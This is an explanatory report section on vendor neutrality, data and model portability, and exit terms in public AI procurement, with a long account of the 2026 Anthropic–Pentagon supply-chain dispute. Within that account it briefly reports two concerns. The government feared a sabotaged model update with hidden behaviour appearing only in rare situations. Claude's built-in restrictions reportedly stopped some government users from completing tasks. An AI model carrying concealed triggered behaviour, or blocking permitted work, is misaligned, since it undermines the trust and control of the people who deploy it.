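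## Vendor neutrality: what it requires and whether it works

Vendor neutrality can refer to three separate rules: specifications must describe a need instead of a brand, systems must let an agency replace one model with another, and the state must neither favour nor punish a supplier for reasons unrelated to the need. An agency can meet one of these without meeting the others.

### Specifications that describe a need

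Under US law, a federal agency's specifications may restrict competition only as far as the agency's needs require. Under long-standing purchasing regulations, an agency may insist on one company's product, or on a feature that only one company offers, only if that product or feature is essential and market research shows that other products cannot meet the need. An agency can also ask for a "brand name or equal", but it must then list the features that an equal product needs.

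The European Union's neutrality rule is Article 42 of its 2014 procurement directive. Specifications may not refer to a particular make, source, process, trade mark or type if this favours or eliminates certain companies or products. A buyer may still make such a reference if the subject of the contract justifies it. It may also make one if it cannot otherwise describe what it wants precisely enough, but it must then add "or equivalent". A specification can break the rule without naming any company. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied the article to a Belgian network operator that wanted sewer pipes made of stoneware or concrete, which excluded a maker of plastic pipes.

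AI specifications can do the same, for example by requiring that an assistant run inside Microsoft Teams. The benefits office in the earlier examples could instead require the assistant to answer 95% of 500 sample questions correctly, cite the rule behind each answer and reply within five seconds. Any vendor could try to meet that standard, and the office could check the result.

Courts enforce these limits. In 2010 the US Interior Department restricted the competition for a new email system to Microsoft's product. Google sued, and in January 2011 the Court of Federal Claims halted the purchase. The department reopened the competition and in 2012 chose Google's product, which the original specification would have excluded. But a small AI company, unlike Google, might not be able to afford such a lawsuit.

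The rule is weaker once an agency uses a product, because the agency can define its need as continued use of that product, as HHS did with Claude.

### Building a system that can change models

In a model-neutral system, the agency's applications send every request in one common format. The request contains the instructions, the documents, the tools the model may use and the required form of the answer. A small program called an adapter translates each request for a particular vendor's model and translates the answer back. With ten applications and four vendors, a common interface needs 14 pieces of code, one for each application and one for each vendor, while direct connections could require 40.

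A routing layer between the applications and the adapters determines which model gets each request. It can send simple questions to a cheap model, send health records only to a model approved for them, and try a second vendor if the first does not respond. It can also log the cost and result of each request, so the agency has its own evidence about each vendor.

The agency also needs its own test set, so that it switches only to a model that meets its standard. After a model passes, the agency could send it 5% of real requests and check the results before moving the rest.

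Finally, the agency needs contracts with at least two vendors, and security approval for both, before it has a reason to switch.

Vendor neutrality costs money. Suppose a neutral design cuts the benefits office's switching cost from $900,000 to $400,000 but costs $100,000 a year to run. If the office switched after three years, it would have spent $300,000 on the design and $400,000 on the move to gain a rival product worth $600,000, so it would do better to skip the design and stay with its vendor.

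The design could still pay for itself by limiting what the current vendor can charge. With it, the vendor could overcharge by only about $133,000 a year before the office gained by leaving, compared with $300,000 without it. The design therefore saves money if the vendor would otherwise have overcharged by more than about $233,000 a year. If ten agencies split the running cost equally, the office pays only $30,000 over three years and ends up $170,000 better off by moving to the rival.

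There are three other costs:

- **Lost features.** A common interface most easily supports what all the models can do. If developers add an exception for one vendor's memory or file-search tool, the applications that use it become harder to move.
- **Repeated security review.** An agency with four vendors that each replace their model once a year has at least four new models to review every year, instead of one.
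- **Dependence on whoever runs the layer.** The operator may hold the prompts, logs and routing rules, and could become as hard to leave as a model vendor. An operator that also sells its own model has a reason to send requests to it.

The layer can also fail. If two models are each available 99% of the time and fail independently, at least one is available 99.99% of the time. But if the layer works only 99% of the time, the agency gets slightly less reliable service than from a single model connected directly.

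### What shared platforms and multi-vendor contracts have shown

In December 2022, the Defense Department awarded the replacement for its cancelled JEDI cloud contract to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a ceiling of $9 billion. A federal agency must normally give every company on such a contract a fair chance at each order, but it can skip the competition if a new order logically follows an earlier one that all of them could compete for. A company that wins the first order for a system can therefore receive later ones without competing again. The contract makes it easier for the department to choose a different cloud for a new project, but does little to help it move an existing one.

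The department's July 2025 AI agreements had a similar limitation. They went to four companies, including Anthropic, but press reports in early 2026 described Claude as the only leading model then in use on classified systems, so the department had no ready replacement for it on those systems.

GSA's USAi platform did better for ordinary chat. When the government ordered agencies to stop using Claude on 27 February 2026, GSA suspended every Anthropic model on USAi the same day, and agencies could still use other vendors' models there. But GSA's single decision also removed Claude for every agency that got it through USAi.

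An operator can also set conditions for joining its platform. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon grew out of talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's own AI platform.

### Anthropic's conditions and the Pentagon's response

Even-handed treatment of vendors has a basis in the US Constitution. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled on a case in which a city had removed a towing company from its list of contractors after the owner refused to support the mayor's campaign. The court held that the First Amendment's protections for free speech and political association limit such retaliation. Federal purchasing rules allow agencies to bar a contractor only to protect the government, not to punish the contractor. In the EU, buyers must treat suppliers equally.

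The Anthropic case is harder because the company had both criticised government policy and refused a contract term. The fullest account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for the military version allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and strike a target by itself.

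In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it must allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

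On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

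The Pentagon mainly argued that it could not rely on a supplier that might restrict what its forces did. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company wanted an approval role in military operations. He later said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company for permission in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

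Michael's memo also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model after delivery, or see the military's prompts. The government then relied on the risk that Anthropic would deliver a sabotaged update. Testing before use reduces this risk but cannot rule out hidden behaviour that appears only in rare situations. However, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

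Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because one of the laws sends such cases directly to the D.C. Circuit. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not given it a proper chance to respond first. The day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract, which suggests that he did not consider the company a saboteur. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a threat.

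The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. One instance involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with how Anthropic resolved the problem.

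The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. According to the ruling, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* (2026), Anthropic had advocated limits on AI for years without penalty. The Pentagon acted only after the company refused a contract term.

The two rulings can partly coexist because they apply laws with different wording. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a system, while the law in the D.C. case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" one. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the D.C. majority read "manipulate" as including skilful control without a bad motive, so the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.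 On that view, a restriction that a vendor openly writes into its contract does not count as manipulation.

CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, warns that the ruling could turn ordinary licence terms into a security risk. Its members have an interest in keeping their terms, but the concern is reasonable because some vendors may stop bidding for defence work if refusing a term can lead to exclusion, leaving the Pentagon with fewer choices. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described other threats.

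The two courts reached opposite conclusions on the constitutional question about much the same events. The D.C. Circuit's timeline explains well why the Pentagon stopped wanting to buy from Anthropic, but not why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from using Claude in unrelated work, which would have protected no military system. Lin's explanation, that officials wanted to make an example of the company, fits that measure better. The case for excluding Claude from the Pentagon's own systems is stronger, but simply not buying it would have provided much of the same protection.

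Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The designation upheld by the D.C. Circuit still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, but civilian agencies can buy it. In August, Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was likely to appeal against Lin's ruling.

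### How quickly agencies replaced Claude

The February order was an unplanned test of how easily agencies can leave an AI vendor. Lin's account and later press reports give these dates:

| Body | Action | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi | 27 February |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | 27 February |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access | 3 March |
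| Treasury | Removed Anthropic models from its systems | Within a week of the order |
| Defense Department | Stopped using Claude | About seven months after the order |

Most civilian agencies cut off access to Claude within days, but they had not necessarily replaced it. HHS announced that it would disable Claude and then, on 2 March, told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency with an interchangeable system would already have known its dependencies. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models, so it may have had no substitute for a time.

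The Pentagon took much longer. On 5 March it gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 11 September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the migration was nearing its end. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), a news report from 20 October, says the withdrawal came more than a month after the deadline and that nobody had explained the delay.

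Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". That was true, but the department still needed about seven months to replace Claude, despite an order from the president. Rewriting prompts probably accounts for little of that time, since Tursio did it in a couple of weeks once it had good tests. Security approval is a more likely cause, because Anthropic's clearance for top-secret work had taken 18 months.

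Seven months may still overstate the technical difficulty. The country was at war, lawsuits made the outcome uncertain, and officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation. The Pentagon had less reason to hurry if it thought it might keep Claude.

No agency appears to have published what the switch cost. Trade associations told the California court that contractors' workflows had been "thrown into disarray" and that some companies had to re-engineer products they sold to the government. One contractor moved to a competing model to serve the Food and Drug Administration, so at least some applications could run on another vendor's model. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100%, but this is little guide to the government's expenses.

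Replacing a model through a routing layer also requires another model that can do the same job, and the government apparently had no substitute for one of Anthropic's. In April, while the government was defending the designations in court, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

A second approved model would also have made the original dispute less serious. The Pentagon objected to a vendor having "veto power" over its operations, but a vendor's refusal does not stop a task if another model is ready to take over. The military could then have used Claude for the work Anthropic allowed and another model for the rest.

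### Which kinds of neutrality can be enforced

Neutral specifications are the easiest to enforce because a vendor can challenge a restrictive requirement at GAO before bids are due, and GAO must decide within 100 days. They mainly protect against capture through tailored requirements. They also help with lock-in, but only if the agency doesn't define its need as the product it already has.

Competitors can't easily sue an agency for building a system that depends on one model, so the agency has to enforce interchangeability itself. It can do this by requiring interchangeability in contracts and testing it with regular trial moves to another model. This reduces lock-in and the risk of suddenly losing a supplier. For a small office, a shared platform is probably the only affordable way to do it.

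A supplier can sue to enforce even-handed treatment, but the outcome is uncertain. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic within a month but took another five months to issue a final ruling, and the D.C. Circuit then reached a different result on the parallel designation. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. Still, the California ruling let civilian agencies return to Claude. Access to the courts therefore reduces the risk that politics will decide which vendors can compete, though no court will force an agency to buy a product it does not want.

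None of these protections would prevent a revenue share. St. Louis County's scoring rule rewarded high commissions, but it named no brand and applied equally to every phone company. The county could also have changed companies at every renewal, and callers would still have paid for the commission.

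## Data portability, model portability and exit terms

An agency may find it hard to leave a vendor that holds the records, settings and training that make its system useful, even if the agency's software can run on any vendor's model. Data portability is the ability to take data out of a system in a form another vendor's system can use. Model portability is the ability to move a trained or adapted model, with its settings and tests, to another vendor or host. Interoperability means two systems can exchange information and use what they receive.

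The benefits office has data portability if it can download its policy manuals and 40,000 past conversations as files that a rival's system can read. It has model portability if it can take the model that the vendor trained on its past cases and run it on another company's servers. The assistant and the case-management software are interoperable if the assistant can look up an applicant's income in the software and write a note back. The office can have any one of these without the others. For example, an assistant may work with the case-management software but offer no way to export its conversations.

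### What an agency can take with it

The table covers an agency leaving a closed model, one that only its vendor or the vendor's partners can run.

| Item | Can the agency usually export it? | Is it useful with another vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and scanned forms | Yes | Yes |
| Conversation logs | Usually | Yes, as examples for testing and training |
| Prompts the agency wrote | Yes | Partly, after rewriting |
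| Test sets and training examples | Yes, if the agency kept them | Yes |
| Settings for agent workflows | Sometimes | Partly, as a description of what to rebuild |
| Agent memory | Often not | Partly, if it consists of readable notes |
| Embeddings and vendor-built search indexes | Often not | Rarely |
| Adapted model weights | Rarely | Only with the same base model |

When a vendor adapts a model for one customer, it often stores the adaptation as a small set of changes to the original model's weights, the numbers learned in training. These changes work only with the original model, so an agency that exported them without that model could not use them. Embeddings are similarly tied to the model that produced them.

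An agency can avoid much of this lock-in by adapting an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. It can then move both the base model and its own changes to another host, but it may have to accept a less capable model.

With a closed model, the training examples are worth more than the adapted weights because the agency can use the examples to train any later model. Test sets are similarly valuable, and the agency should keep a copy outside the vendor's tools. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that OpenAI scheduled its Evals testing service to shut down on 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic planned to retire one of its models. A customer that relied on both companies would have had to rebuild its tests while replacing the model.

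### The White House memorandum

In memorandum M-25-22, issued on 3 April 2025, OMB tells federal agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when buying AI. The memo covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts once the agency uses an option to renew or extend them after that date. Most contracts with yearly options should therefore have come under the memo by autumn 2026.

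The memo does not apply to intelligence agencies, national security systems, most AI for research, or AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work. It also exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, but this depends partly on how the agency uses them. Word-processing software used mainly for its AI functions would probably fall under the memo. The exemption for national security systems is a large gap because it covers the Pentagon's classified systems, where replacing Claude took about seven months.

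Contracts under the memo must, where applicable, include terms on lock-in. OMB lists four kinds of protection:

- The vendor passes on the knowledge needed to run the system.
- The agency can move its data and models.
- The agency has rights to code and models produced under the contract.
- Licensing and pricing are transparent.

OMB says these protections can vary, and it sets no file format, deadline or price. An agency could arguably comply with one vague sentence on each protection.

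Contracts must permanently prohibit the vendor from using the agency's non-public inputs and outputs to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. Vendors may keep agency data only when they reasonably need it for the contract. Agencies must also have a process for keeping the components that operate and monitor a system available for as long as they need them.

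OMB suggests that agencies give credit to bidders that avoid minimum spending requirements, tying and exclusive discounts that concentrate purchases with one vendor. Microsoft's offer of free Copilot to its existing office software customers looks much like these arrangements.

Under the memo, an agency that decides not to extend a contract should then work with the vendor to agree on the format of the data, when access expires and how to transfer everything. That is too late, because the vendor is about to lose the customer and has little reason to be generous. The agency would get better terms by settling these points before it signs, while several vendors still want the contract.

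One of the memo's most useful provisions for portability is that agencies evaluating a system independently must use test data that they have defined themselves and that the vendor cannot access. An agency that follows this rule can use the same data to test a rival's model.

### GSA's AI clause

GSA went further by writing a standard contract clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required vendors to provide tools for exporting all government data, including conversation history, uploaded documents and custom knowledge bases. The files had to be in an open, machine-readable format, such as JSON or XML, and preserve the links between records so that another system could reconstruct them.

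An exported file can be readable but incomplete. Suppose a benefits office exports 40,000 conversations but loses the case numbers that connect them to applicants. Caseworkers using a new assistant could search the text, but they could not look up what the office had already told a particular family.

The first draft also banned proprietary formats that create "vendor dependencies". Taken literally, this could rule out almost any useful feature that rivals lack. GSA published a revised draft on 17 June, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). According to the law firm Alston & Bird, this version required documented programming interfaces for exporting data and prohibited only formats and restrictions that "materially impair" the government's ability to retrieve or move that data.

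BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, still objected. It argued in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) that customers may be unable to export everything in a form that works seamlessly elsewhere. It wanted GSA to exclude vendors' own source code and model weights, and to acknowledge that the new system may need some adaptation.

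BSA's members benefit when customers stay, but the objection is partly right, because a vendor doesn't control a rival's product and can't guarantee that its export will work there. It can export complete files and document them. An exclusion for model weights would be a bigger problem if it also covered weights adapted with an agency's own data. Both drafts gave the government ownership of such adaptations, but not of the base model.

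The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, which lets GSA depart from its usual purchasing regulations before making a formal rule. According to Will, contracting officers can also choose to add the clause to existing contracts. The law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue in an update scheduled for 6 November.

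The final clause requires a contractor to make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new models at the same time before replacing a model. The overlap must last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Judging by Tursio's experience with prompts, 30 days could be enough for an agency with good tests ready but too short for one without them.

The protection is weaker when the agency buys through a reseller. If another company controls the model's retirement, the reseller only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor model when it becomes available.

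The clause also creates a risk for agencies that forget to ask for their material. Zava reports that at the end of a contract, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom work, including adapted weights, embeddings and indexes, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects residents' privacy but can't be undone, so an agency should delay it until its new system has loaded the export and passed a test.

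Will also reports that if an agency ends an order because the contractor failed, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the order's value. The benefits office could therefore recover at most $250,000 on a $1 million order, against a switching cost of $900,000, and an agency that had placed a $1 order under one of the near-free offers could recover at most 25 cents.

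### The EU's switching rules and model clauses

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives cloud customers a legal right to switch providers. It covers rented computing and software used over the internet, so it probably covers most hosted language models. Contracts must let a customer start switching with no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer. If that is technically impossible, the provider must explain why and finish within seven months. After the transfer period, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

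Providers may charge customers for switching until 12 January 2027, but no more than the switch costs the provider. All switching charges are banned from that date. The ban does not cover early termination penalties, which can be much larger. If the benefits office had two years left on a contract worth $1 million a year and the penalty for leaving were 20% of the remaining value, it would pay $400,000, more than twice the $150,000 it expects to spend on moving its data.

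It is also unclear whether a customer can use the Act to end a fixed-term contract early, or only to have its data transferred. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* says neither the European Commission nor the Council has settled the question.

The right to export covers the customer's inputs and outputs and data generated by its use of the service, but excludes material protected as the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets. A provider could argue that this exclusion includes adapted weights and search indexes. Providers of infrastructure, such as rented servers, must take reasonable steps to help the customer achieve similar results on the new service. Providers of finished software mainly have to offer open interfaces and export data in a common format.

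Services built mostly for one customer are already exempt from the ban on charges and some of the technical rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed further exemptions in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, these would cover custom-made services and some smaller providers under older contracts. The proposal was still under negotiation in June 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). It would weaken the rules for some of the customers who need them most, because custom systems are usually the hardest to replace. However, a small provider that priced an old contract assuming the customer would stay could lose money if the customer left early.

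The EU also has voluntary model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, which a group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025. One version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version is for other systems. The clauses cover areas such as risk management, documentation, human oversight and rights to data sets, and can require the supplier to hand data sets over. But they leave out payment, liability and most intellectual property terms. A public body that used them alone would have no limit on the renewal price, so it needs to add its own exit terms.

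### What happened when people could keep their phone numbers

The best evidence on whether portability changes prices comes from the phone industry. Customers used to lose their number when they switched companies, until regulators required companies to let them keep it.

From May 1993, American businesses could keep their toll-free numbers when they switched carriers. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (Viard, 2007) examines AT&T's contracts with business customers before and after the change. AT&T reduced its margins on contracts that included toll-free calls, so portability helped customers who stayed as well as those who left. These customers were organisations with negotiated contracts, so they resemble public agencies more closely than households do.

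In November 2003, American mobile customers gained the right to keep their numbers when they switched carriers. In *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, Minjung Park (2011) found useful but modest price drops afterwards of about 1% for plans with the fewest minutes, 5% for medium plans and 7% for plans with the most minutes.

Sean Lyons's *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (2006) compared countries and found that portability lowered prices and increased switching where customers could move their number within five days. Where transfers took longer, it found no clear effect on either. A right to export AI data may therefore achieve little without a deadline.

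Portability does not necessarily help small companies. Shi, Chiang and Rhee (2006) argued that number portability in Hong Kong helped large mobile networks gain customers, because calls within a network were cheaper and larger networks had more people to call. Something similar could happen with AI if agencies used portability to switch to the vendor that already supplied most of their other software.

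### Why free exports have not emptied the clouds

In January 2024, Google stopped charging customers to move their data out when they left its cloud, and AWS and Microsoft followed in March. Google and Microsoft required customers to close their accounts, and customers generally had 60 days to move. An organisation that wanted to use two clouds at once still had to pay.

More than a year later, the CMA reported a low switching rate, which suggests that these offers changed little, although some of its data probably predates them. Exit fees had been a small part of the cost of switching, so removing them changed the decision only for customers who were already close to leaving.

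Losing their number is a large part of what makes it hard for customers to change phone company. Once they can keep it, the new service works much like the old one. But an agency that changes AI assistants can use its old data only after rebuilding the setup around it.

Portability can matter even for an agency that uses only a simple chat assistant. Suppose leaving would cost a small agency $80,000, half of it for converting documents and saved projects, and a rival product is worth $60,000 more over the contract. The agency would stay. If it could export them in a usable form for free, leaving would cost only $40,000, and it would switch.

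The benefits office would gain much less from a free export, because most of its $900,000 switching cost would remain.

### A minimum set of exit terms

A contract can reduce more of the cost if it also covers the work around the data. The benefits office could ask every bidder to accept these five terms:

1. On request, the vendor will export all documents, conversations, prompts, workflow settings, agent memory and training examples. The files will be in a documented, open format that keeps the links between records.
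2. The vendor will deliver the export within 30 days. It will keep the old system running at the contract price for up to six months while the office moves, and delete nothing until the office confirms in writing that the export works.
3. For 90 days, the vendor's engineers will document the workflows and links and answer the new vendor's questions, at hourly rates fixed in the contract.
4. At renewal, the price per user or per token will rise by no more than 3% a year and will not exceed what the vendor charges new government customers.
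5. Once a year, the vendor will export a sample. The office will load it into another system and run its tests, and the vendor will correct any missing or unusable data within 30 days.

Some of these exit terms have precedents. A long-standing federal clause for service contracts can require a contractor to help with the transition for up to 90 days after the contract expires. The Data Act's 30-day period shows that a short deadline for moving data is realistic for many services.

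The invented figures below show how the terms might change the office's switching cost, after paying for the vendor's help.

| Part of the switching cost | Without the terms | With them | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data and its format | $150,000 | $30,000 | Open format and yearly rehearsal |
| Adapted model | $50,000 | $30,000 | Export of training examples |
| Prompts and agent workflows | $200,000 | $140,000 | Help from the vendor's engineers |
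| Test sets, and running both systems | $100,000 | $60,000 | Contract price during the move, and tests ready from the rehearsal |
| Links to other software | $150,000 | $110,000 | Help from the vendor's engineers |
| Security authorisation | $100,000 | $100,000 | None of the terms |
| Staff habits and retraining | $100,000 | $100,000 | None of the terms |
| Repurchased licences | $50,000 | $50,000 | None of the terms |
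| Total | $900,000 | $620,000 | |

Over three years, the better rival would bring the office $600,000 in benefits, so the office would lose $20,000 by switching even with these terms. Over four years, the benefits would reach $800,000, and the office would switch with these terms but stay without them.

The table omits the price cap because the cap makes it cheaper to stay rather than easier to leave. Without a cap, the vendor could charge up to $620,000 more than an equally good rival over three years, because switching would cost the office that much. If the office pays $1 million a year, a 3% cap limits the total increase over the same period to about $184,000. The cap is therefore the most valuable of the five terms if the main danger is a price rise.

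The cap on renewal prices has to apply to the price the office actually pays, unlike the OneGov renewals, which fix only a discount. Comparing that price with what new customers pay is also important because AI prices often fall. If the vendor halved its price for everyone else, a 3% cap alone would not stop it from charging the office the old price.

A cap doesn't help if the product gets worse, the vendor retires it or the government orders agencies to stop using it. In those cases the other terms matter more, especially the rehearsal. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi on the same day as the February 2026 order, so an agency that had planned to export its material only when it left might have been too late. Exporting a full copy every few months would protect against this, though the agency would have to store residents' records securely.

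Vendors will charge for these promises. A company that cannot raise its price later has less reason to offer a nearly free first year, and a small company may struggle to build export tools for each customer. The office could reduce that burden by using the same export format as other agencies. It has much less bargaining power than GSA, which can negotiate one set of terms for the whole government and let cities copy them.

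### Do agencies include these terms and use them?

There is little evidence on how often AI contracts contain exit terms. The closest check dates from 2016, when GAO compared 21 cloud contracts at five federal agencies with ten recommended practices, including specifying how data would return to the agency when the service ended. Seven of the contracts followed all ten practices, and one followed none. Even when a contract contains an exit term, the agency may not be able to use it.

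No one appears to have published an audit of exit terms in AI contracts under M-25-22. OMB told GSA to set up an online collection of useful contract language and negotiated costs, but only the executive branch can see it. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether agencies are copying good terms from each other.

HHS's planned sole-source award for Claude suggests that some contracts still lack workable exit terms. A transition period at an agreed price could have covered the gap before the competition without a new award.

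An auditor could learn a lot from a small sample of AI contracts by checking each one for the five terms, then asking the agency when it last loaded an export into another system and how many of the agency's tests that system passed. If the agency has no answer, it has never tried to use its right to leave.
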